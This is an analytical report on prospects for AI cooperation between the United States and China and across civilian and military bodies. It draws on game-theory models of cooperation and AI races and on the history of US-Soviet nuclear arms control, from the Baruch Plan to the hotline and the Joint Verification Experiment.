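# Cooperation on AI between rival states and across civilian and military sectors: prospects and limits

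## What does cooperation on AI between rivals, and between civilian and military bodies, mean?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), but neither government gave up the AI race. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in that race.

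The argument for cooperation between rival states is that some of AI's dangers cross borders, so no state can remove them by acting only at home. Criminals in one country can attack a second with a model trained in a third, and an AI system that escaped human direction (researchers call this loss of control) would not be confined to one country. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which the United States and China both signed, describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". A problem that rivals all want reduced, but that none can reduce enough alone, is a shared priority area. It is unclear whether such problems are enough to keep rivals working together when each fears that the other will gain more from the work, and when armies use the same models as offices and hospitals.

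### The two divides

One divide is between states. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) calls the United States and China the two leading AI powers. A Belfer Center report of December 2025 quotes Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence" and Xi Jinping's demand for "complete self-reliance". A White House memo also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Still, the two countries trade with each other on a large scale and want to go on doing so.

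Other states do not all side with one or the other. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, an analysis from July 2026, treats Russia as the third major player in military AI. European states have often brought other states together. The Netherlands began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and Austria has sponsored a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Many other states build no frontier models. They have votes and a stake in the outcome, but they cannot offer to hold back models of their own in exchange for another state's restraint.

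States also align differently depending on the issue. In October 2025, the United States and Russia voted against a UN resolution calling for talks about military AI, while China voted for it.

The divide also varies by profession. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Companies have also worked across the divide. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. Contact between the two governments on AI is more recent and more limited. Their presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023.

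The other divide is between civilian ministries, companies and scientists and the armed forces. Companies want to sell their models and scientists want to publish, while armies want to keep their methods from the enemy. International work therefore tends to stay on one side of this divide. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) had two Chinese co-leads and one from Cambridge, with contributors from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and European universities. It acknowledges that military uses bring a range of risks but leaves them out of the study. The REAIM organisers, by contrast, brought private companies into a discussion about armed forces but did not invite Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

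At the September summit, the two governments likewise handled civilian and military matters separately. Besides the AI incident channel, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If a military AI system malfunctions, it is not obvious which of the two channels an official should use.

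A single announcement can also involve both divides. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, a civilian finance official, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the US Commerce Department had moved that same week to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, so the US was intensifying its economic competition with China while announcing an agreement on military AI.

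### One technology, two kinds of user

Civilian and military AI are hard to separate because the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes weapons and other military systems that run on models first developed in civilian contexts. It also warns that as such systems become central to war, ordinary civilian advances take on security relevance, and governments may restrict the movement of people, research and AI services for military advantage. World military spending on AI has doubled from $4.6 billion, according to an estimate cited by the Belfer Center. Because civilian and military AI overlap, rules on civilian models also affect what armies can adapt, and trade measures aimed at an army affect companies and laboratories.

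Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, usually supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Anyone with a copy of a finished model can move it as a file, but chips are physical goods that a government can license, count or withhold. This makes compute both a tool of rivalry and a candidate for joint control. According to Bessent, Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best chip that China could buy under US licence in November 2026, and the new restrictions covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

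As a working definition, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed meaning and lists four competing views: capability relative to today's best models, the wording adopted at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul; capability combined with the potential for severe harm; a threshold of training compute; and the view that the term is hype. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "particularly capable general-purpose AI".

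How an agreement defines the AI it covers determines whom its rules bind. A compute threshold is easy to write down and relatively easy to measure, but better training methods can produce a dangerous model that falls below it. A definition based on capability, such as the World Internet Conference's, which sets no fixed thresholds, still applies as the technology advances, but it leaves two governments that distrust each other to argue over whether a given model meets it.

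### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that scholars define cooperation and related terms differently, but they offer workable definitions. They use cooperation as the broader term, covering both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge a shared view or agree on common goals, then pursue them independently and in parallel. Their example is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed their intent to guide AI towards good uses without undertaking any joint effort. Collaboration means pursuing shared goals jointly, as in a research and testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that then examined advanced models.

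The same terms apply to civilian and military bodies. A defence ministry and a civilian regulator are coordinating if they adopt the same testing standard and apply it separately, and collaborating if their staff test a model together.

The difference matters for rivals because coordination requires very little trust, since no party has to give another access to its facilities. Collaboration requires more, which is why the example of it involves two close allies. A claim that two rivals are "cooperating on AI" can therefore refer to either a joint laboratory or a paragraph in a communiqué, and is unclear unless it specifies which kind of cooperation is meant.

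### How much an agreement asks

Coordination and collaboration describe how parties act. Agreements also differ in depth of commitment, and four depths are worth keeping apart.

The shallowest form of cooperation is a shared statement, in which governments endorse a common position and each then does as it sees fit. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side gained the right to inspect the other's command system. Even the wording can differ between governments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that after the September 2026 summit the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for all AI, while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue".

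A communication channel requires somewhat more, because each end needs officials who can answer and both sides need some common idea of what deserves a message. Berkowitz pointed out that the September announcement left open which incidents would justify using the new channel. A hotline is a typical confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons.

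In joint technical work, specialists from both sides work on the same problem. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together in the Joint Verification Experiment on ways to check compliance with nuclear agreements. Such close cooperation can itself cause harm, because joint research may advance dangerous capabilities, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage.

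The deepest commitment is a verified limit, in which each party gives something up and the others can confirm that it has. For AI, this might be a cap on the compute used in a single training run, with a technical method for attesting to the amount. Bucknall and colleagues judge that secure hardware for such checks is at an early stage of development. A limit without a check is a shallow commitment, even on an important subject. Bessent described the November understanding as holding that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. He mentioned no way to confirm that either army observes this limit, so on present evidence it is a shared statement.

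Shallow cooperation can be more useful than deep cooperation. A hotline that is answered in a crisis may do more good than a treaty limit that both sides secretly evade. States also do not have to move through the depths of cooperation in order, though work at one depth can prepare for work at another. The Joint Verification Experiment set no limits itself, but it helped advance arms control agreements.

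### What "sustained" means

Signing an agreement is easier to observe than sustained cooperation. Cooperation is sustained if the parties keep doing what they agreed to do after a diplomatic crisis, a change of government, and a large advance in the technology. It is not enough for the agreement to remain formally in force. Officials must still answer messages, scientists must still meet, and inspectors must still be given access.

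The short history of military AI diplomacy already shows how each of these shocks can damage cooperation. The war in Ukraine kept Russia out of REAIM from the start. The summits have continued, with a fourth planned for Nairobi in April 2027, but Russia now calls the process "destructive", and a forum without one of the main military powers has not achieved cooperation across the divide that matters most for war. The American Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023 under President Biden, is an example of the second test. Just Security reports that the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, despite considerable support for it among like-minded states.

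Technical change is a slower danger and may be the worst one for AI. Bucknall and colleagues observe that safeguards that seem sufficient when nobody considers a technology sensitive may become inadequate once its security risks are evident. Their examples are nuclear research before governments brought it under security control and AI in the early 2000s. An exchange of laboratory staff that worried no one in 2005 could be seen as a leak today. A rule can also become outdated if it names a particular model size or kind of chip.

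### Who expects what

People who think shared danger is enough to start cooperation tend to reason from self-preservation. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that the bar for cooperation need not be high. He thinks a shared perception of threat may bring even strategic rivals to the table, though he does not claim it will keep them there. He cites the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation, along with recent UN agreements on cybercrime and the oceans. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, written after the May summit in Beijing, also calls the long-term prospects for US-China cooperation on AI promising. Greminger's precedents show that governments with opposed world views can reach agreements. But some governments expect AI to decide who prevails,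 while nobody expected a military advantage from depleting the ozone layer.

That expectation is central to the opposing view that rivalry will defeat any worthwhile agreement. Greminger quotes Trump's blunt version of the premise in order to disagree with it: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." If Trump is right, the leader should refuse any restraint that might endanger its lead, and the follower should refuse any that would keep it in second place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Yet he agreed to the incident channel at the same summit. Apparently, even a firm believer in the race can accept an arrangement that does not set him back in it.

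Advocates of narrow deals look for measures that leave each side's position in the AI race unchanged. Bessent wants the two countries to "harbor no illusions" about their differences and says that the rule on human involvement in military action has "nothing to do with competition". Bucknall and colleagues make a similar case on technical grounds. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or joint model evaluations, chiefly because the parties can write down or confirm what they all already know without handing over anything new. But a deal chosen because it does not affect anyone's position in the race may also leave most of the danger in place. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists whom Stanford's DigiChina project consulted after the May summit found the promise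 of the new US-China channels uncertain.

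## When is it in a rival's interest to cooperate, and to keep cooperating?

A government that signs an agreement on AI has to keep deciding whether to honour it, because no court or police force can compel it to. Political scientists study that decision with simple games in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect (break the deal), and the outcome for each depends on both choices. The games are crude, but they help explain how two governments can both want restraint and still fail to achieve it.

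### Cheating for gain and cheating from fear

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Suppose the United States and China each promise to cap the compute in any single training run. If China keeps to the cap, the United States can get ahead by secretly exceeding it. If China exceeds the cap, the United States has to exceed it too or fall behind. The United States does better by cheating in either case, and Chinese officials can reason the same way. Both countries then race, although both would have preferred the cap.

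In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers to stay if the others do, and leaves only if he suspects that someone else is about to. Two governments are in the same position if both would rather hold back a powerful AI model until they know how to control it, since a model that escaped control would endanger its owner too. Each will still rush if it expects the other to.

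Reassurance can be enough in a stag hunt, so hotlines, visits and shared test results may help there. It achieves nothing in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each side is right to fear being cheated and only a penalty will change the outcome. Much of the disagreement about AI diplomacy is about which game the governments are in. The pursuit of a secret advantage in cyberattack looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Loss of control looks like a stag hunt, provided leaders believe in the danger, but a leader who thinks it is science fiction will play the prisoner's dilemma even if it is real.

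*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example of officials overlooking the cooperative outcome. In 1903 a British army memo assessed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. On that basis it favoured building, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. An argument for racing in AI that compares only winning and losing likewise omits the possibility that neither side races.

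Jervis argues that the harm a state suffers if it cooperates while its rival cheats does the most to drive states apart. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, was relaxed about disturbances on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to interfere early. Conditions for cooperation are best when being cheated does little harm but a collapse of the deal does a lot. Whether AI fits depends on how quickly a technical lead turns into power over others. The victim can catch up if cheating gives the rival only a few months' head start on something both sides will have anyway, but waiting is reckless if cheating gives the rival permanent dominance.

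### When defence looks like attack

Even two states that only want to be safe can frighten each other. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid a German port or cut Germany off from its colonies, whatever the British intended.

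The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Where they can, Jervis expects peaceful states to recognise one another and to get early warning of aggression, because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons before using them. States can also agree to ban those weapons. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction hopeless because a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis partly disagrees, because a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's territory, and a fort or a fixed gun comes close to that.

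Most AI can serve both defence and attack. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software, so that engineers can repair them, will find the same flaws in a rival's. States also get less early warning. Jervis assumes that buying offensive weapons takes time and is hard to hide, which is true of a large data centre but not of an army putting an existing civilian model to a new use. Some measures are almost purely defensive. Guarding a model against theft, or building a reliable way to shut it down, gives a state no new means of attack. But defences can also make an attack possible. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences over the battlefield, and a country with well-protected networks may likewise feel freer to attack someone else's.

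### How the future can hold a deal together

Rivals usually meet more than once, which changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 5 points in a round where it cheats a cooperating partner (T, for temptation), 3 where both cooperate (R, reward), 1 where both defect (P, punishment) and 0 where it cooperates and the other cheats (S, the sucker's payoff). In a single round, each side scores more by cheating, whatever the other does. In the repeated version, the game goes on indefinitely and each side threatens permanent retaliation, meaning that after one act of cheating it will never cooperate again.

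The result depends on d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight a player places on the next round compared with the present one. This weight is low if leaders are impatient or think the game may end soon.

Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which simplifies to:

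d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5

A player who values the next round at least half as much as the present one will keep the deal, even without trust or goodwill.

That assumes the victim notices after one round. If cheating goes unseen for k rounds, the cheat collects 5 points in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ 0.5. This requires d to be at least about 0.84 when k = 4 and about 0.93 when k = 10. If a round lasts three months, k = 4 means the cheating stays hidden for a year. The deal then fails, even between perfectly patient governments, if the chance of the game ending each quarter is more than about 16 per cent.

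Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a condition of the same form, but his time lag includes the time taken to respond to cheating as well as to detect it. Governments can be slow to act on violations they know about. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If detecting cheating takes four rounds and responding takes another four, the d needed to sustain cooperation rises to 0.92.

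The calculation treats each state as a single decision-maker, although a company could break an AI limit without its government's knowledge. It leaves out false alarms, which could set off permanent retaliation against a party that had done nothing wrong. Permanent retaliation also hurts the state that carries it out, so a rival may doubt the threat.

For AI, the model's most important omission is that payoffs can change. Suppose a secret training run gave the side that cheated such an advantage that it still earned 3 points a round after the other side stopped cooperating. Then no value of d below 1 would be enough to deter cheating, however quickly inspectors caught it. Trump's prediction that whoever wins the AI race will "win, period" amounts to a claim that AI would change the payoffs in this way.

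### Gaining more than the rival

Governments may also judge a bargain by relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with their rival. If each side accounts for this by subtracting a share L of the other's payoff from its own, mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 3L and mutual defection 1 − L. Successful cheating is still worth 5 because the victim gets nothing. The threshold becomes (2 + 3L)/(4 + L).

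| Share of the rival's payoff subtracted (L) | Lowest d if cheating goes unseen for 1 round | Lowest d if it goes unseen for 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation is impossible at L = 1, because each side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Mutual cooperation is then worth no more than mutual defection, so the threat of ending it gives neither side a reason to comply. When L is below 1, concern about the rival makes a deal more fragile but does not rule it out.

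Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, made this concern central to a long dispute. Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and others had used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to argue that self-interested states can cooperate without a world government. Grieco, a realist (the school that sees world politics as a struggle for security and power), replied that they had misread what states want, because states also fear that a partner will gain more and become a stronger enemy. He modelled this fear as a penalty on the gap between the two payoffs. The L = 0.5 row of the table represents a state that weighs the gap as heavily as its own payoff.

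The replies did not deny that states compare their gains. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) explains this by the situation states are in rather than by what they want. In its model, states care only about their own returns, but a partner's gain becomes dangerous if the losses from war are low enough that the partner could use that gain to attack. The same states can cooperate when those losses are too high for war to be a real option.

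*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but much less so if there are more competitors or if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. If the game in the earlier calculation is changed to a stag hunt, with mutual cooperation worth 5 and cheating worth 3, the threshold at L = 0.5 falls from 0.78 to 0.2. With more competitors, a state that loses a little ground to one partner may gain ground on eight others. This is less reassuring for AI, where the United States and China are so far ahead that each mainly watches the other.

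Fearon argues that relative gains block a deal only if the states cannot promise not to exploit a future advantage and cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance between them. He finds little sign of this problem in the trade disputes that Grieco studied, where negotiators haggled over advantage but hardly feared that the other side would use its profits to threaten them. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a 2024 blog post, goes further and argues that the division of any good is ultimately relative, so the labels "absolute" and "relative" obscure more than they explain.

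Both of Fearon's conditions are easier to meet for AI than for tariffs. Armies can use the gains directly, and the gains are hard to divide because nobody knows in advance who will benefit most. Bucknall and colleagues note that some safety techniques also improve performance, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Two governments that shared such a technique would struggle to work out which owed the other compensation. I therefore expect relative gains to be a serious obstacle to joint research on powerful models but a minor one to a hotline.

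### The fight over terms

Even if both governments are patient and monitoring works, they still have to choose one deal out of many. A cap on training compute could be set at today's American level, at the Chinese level or somewhere in between, and each choice suits one side better.

Fearon's model has two phases. In the first, two states hold out for the version of the deal they prefer, and both suffer from having no agreement until one gives way. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the terms they have chosen. A long future helps sustain cooperation in the second phase because retaliation can do more harm over time. But it makes agreement harder to reach in the first phase, because better terms will bring benefits for longer and are therefore worth holding out longer to get.

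His formula for the average wait shows how strong this effect can be. If r is the yearly rate at which states discount the future, the average wait in years is (x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]), where x − y is the difference between the two deals and c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs of going without one. With x = 1, y = 0, both costs at 5 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the average wait is one year. If the states are twice as patient, with a rate of 5 per cent, it is two years. These averages apply to cases in which neither side gives way at once. The result is less certain if the parties can offer compromises freely, because some bargaining models then predict immediate agreement.

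Fearon's historical example is the early Cold War. In 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave Washington bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. Dulles knew the arms race was expensive, but he thought the Soviets would tire first. An American official who expects export controls to hold China back, or a Chinese official who expects domestic chips to catch up, has the same reason to wait.

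In the model, states that think nobody could enforce a limit have no reason to bargain hard over it. Fearon expects them to talk about monitoring, sign vague statements for political purposes, or not bargain at all. The lack of open quarrels about cheating in AI talks is therefore poor evidence that cheating would not be a problem, because the talks may not have reached anything worth cheating on. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, similarly argues that analysts should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to make an agreement enforceable.

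A short-lived deal should take less time to negotiate than a permanent one because less is at stake in its terms, so an AI limit that expires after two years might be easier to agree on than a permanent limit. Between equally powerful states, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce than an even one, because the side with the worse terms has more reason to break it. A freeze that locked in one country's lead would have this weakness from the start.

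### When inspection exposes too much

The calculation above suggests that closer monitoring would discourage cheating by lowering k. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states often refuse such monitoring because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

In one model, one state might arm and another watches it. The watcher needs at least a certain chance of catching a violation, or the other side will cheat. The inspected state can tolerate openness only up to a certain level, beyond which the watcher would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can tolerate, no agreement can work. If openness did not carry this risk, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the inspected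 state could open up until cheating became pointless. In this model, then, agreements fail because of the side effects of inspection rather than distrust.

By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet he continued to obstruct inspectors. The inspectors most needed to see sites such as his palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

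Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build and spies could count them, so no country had to let foreign inspectors into its shipyards. Monitoring aircraft would have required intrusive inspection, because factories that made civilian planes could switch quickly to military ones. Britain refused such inspection, partly because it would have revealed how few war supplies the country had. In the Cold War, too, most superpower agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

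Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases therefore matter, though fear of exposure may not have caused all of that arming. Fearon reads some of the same history differently. He thinks many American officials in the 1950s would have preferred an arms race even with good monitoring, and that complaints about verification were often a respectable cover for disliking the terms. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that expects to win a race should prefer to get the same result more cheaply by agreement. This is right if the two sides agree on who would win. Dulles was confident that the United States would win, but it is doubtful that Moscow agreed.

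AI resembles the aircraft more than the battleships. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because cyber weapons are not large objects that look different from civilian goods. A data centre may hold a company's trade secrets, a hospital's records and an army's planning software, so an inspector who looks closely enough to find a banned training run could learn much else. States could avoid this problem by restricting civilian and military uses together. The interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made it easy to check for tanks, but everyone else would have lost their cars and trucks. A limit on all very large training runs would work in the same way, and its drawback would be whatever civilian users lost. A trusted third party that reports only whether a state is complying could also help, as could better ways to monitor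 from outside.

### What models of an AI race assume

Unlike the repeated game, models of AI races usually have a finish line. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its system is safe with a probability equal to the safety level it chose, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

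Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by g. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − g. Overtaking is worth about s − g to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the degree of enmity between the teams. The follower will therefore hold back as long as s is no higher than g/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster (1 − s) is 80 per cent. If enmity is halved, the chance falls to 60 per cent. With enmity at 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. If the teams are level, safety falls to zero at any degree of enmity.

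Armstrong and colleagues also found that danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for transparency. Monitoring can support a limit that both sides have accepted, but without such a limit, information about a rival's progress may increase the danger.

These results depend heavily on the payoffs. With full enmity, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster that destroys everyone's prospects. Few governments would say so if asked. Suppose instead that, for each side, winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster -5. The level of safety the leader can maintain then rises from g to 6g, so a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety.

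Equally matched teams would still race to the bottom, but only because the model lets an arbitrarily small cut in safety decide the contest. If cuts must come in steps of 0.1, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each team's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When both teams are fully safe, each has an even chance of winning, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 is certain to win, but the one-in-ten chance of disaster brings its expected payoff to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so it does better to stay safe. If each team expects the other to abandon safety altogether, however, it gains nothing by being careful alone, because the reckless team will win and cause the disaster anyway.

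Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion without algebra in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They describe a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Their case is strongest if leaders accept that a rushed system could turn on its makers. A government that puts the chance of this near zero, or thinks its own engineers will manage the risk, faces a prisoner's dilemma instead, and will keep a promise to slow down only if it fears retaliation.

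## What does the record of nuclear arms control show?

The United States has negotiated over nuclear weapons since 1946, first with the Soviet Union and then with Russia. The two sides' commitments have ranged from setting up a teletype line to destroying whole classes of missile. No other pair of rivals has as long a record of such negotiations. But the record includes only a handful of cases, nearly all between governments that could destroy each other.

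### The Baruch Plan

The first proposal was the most ambitious. In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, whereas later agreements left civilian nuclear industry in national hands, under inspection. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to shield a violator from punishment.

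Moscow wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of all bombs first and talks about controls afterwards. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further. Soviet scientists tested their own bomb in August 1949.

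Each government had good reasons for the order it preferred. The United States had the only bombs and would have carried all the risk of giving them up early. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while its rival was still armed, and American scientists would still have known how to build bombs after the United States scrapped its arsenal. Stalin might have refused any version of the plan, since his programme was well under way. But an AI agreement that asked the country in second place to open its laboratories before the leader stopped work would face the same quarrel over who goes first.

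### Channels and rules of conduct

The first agreements that worked were much smaller. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American staff needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which opened in August 1963. It was a teletype link rather than a telephone, so that each side could write in its own language and translate carefully.

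The hotline let Washington and Moscow communicate directly without limiting weapons or revealing secrets. They first made real use of it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the crew. Soviet commanders might otherwise have read the flight as an intervention. Both governments have since modernised the equipment several times. The hotline has outlasted the treaties, but in November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the presidents' secure line still existed but was not in use.

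The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger, close encounters between Soviet and American forces at sea. Warships shadowed each other, and aircraft made low passes over the other side's decks. In 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American carrier. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other's ships. It did not cover submerged submarines, whose value depended on secrecy.

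Naval officers from both sides also met every year to review the past year's incidents, mostly out of public view. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings went on through most of the bitter early 1980s. The agreement, which formally remains in force, did not stop deliberate confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to enforce Moscow's view of its territorial waters.

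### Sharing a safety device

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear warhead from working until someone enters a code held by a higher authority. The United States developed these locks because it had placed thousands of warheads in Europe, some with allied forces, and a rogue officer or a hostile crowd might seize one. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to fit the locks to all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

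A lock on a Soviet warhead would also make Americans safer, and Moscow had its own reasons to want one. A historical study, *Warsaw Pact*, describes how the Cuban missile crisis made Soviet leaders more determined to keep nuclear operations under strict central control. At the height of the crisis, Fidel Castro had urged them to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American forces invaded Cuba.

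Accounts differ on what the United States shared with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues write that it shared "basic designs" in the early 1960s. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has studied the episode in detail, describes the sharing of only a general concept. His account fits the best-known step, a December 1962 speech in Michigan in which John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, publicly described the locks in the hope that Soviet officials would take up the idea. American engineers did not work on Soviet warheads in either account. The influence of the American example is also uncertain, because the Soviet Union already wanted tighter control.

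On either account, sharing was possible because the early locks were simple. An American official could explain one without revealing how the warhead worked. Engineers built later locks deep into the weapon, so explaining them would have revealed much more.

### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the two governments signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The US Senate did not ratify it for sixteen years, largely because American officials doubted that they could verify Soviet compliance. They estimated the size of Soviet tests from distant seismic readings, but rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried shock waves better than rock in Nevada, so a bomb of the same size looked bigger there. Some Americans accused Moscow of cheating because of these readings.

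The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed the technical dispute. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The method the United States favoured used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed the size of the explosion. Both teams also took seismic readings to compare the two methods.

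By 1990 the governments had agreed on detailed checks, and the treaty came into force that December. The new rules let the host install devices that kept the cables from picking up information about the warhead. This was a practical solution to the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which an inspector learns too much. The solution took years of technical work, and it settled an argument about a limit both sides had already accepted on paper.

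### Missiles and overflights

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying new missiles aimed at Western Europe. NATO responded in 1983 by deploying American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks that November. *Elusive Equality* (Vigil, 2014) begins the history of the treaty in 1969, so the deal that Reagan and Gorbachev seemed to reach quickly had taken nearly two decades.

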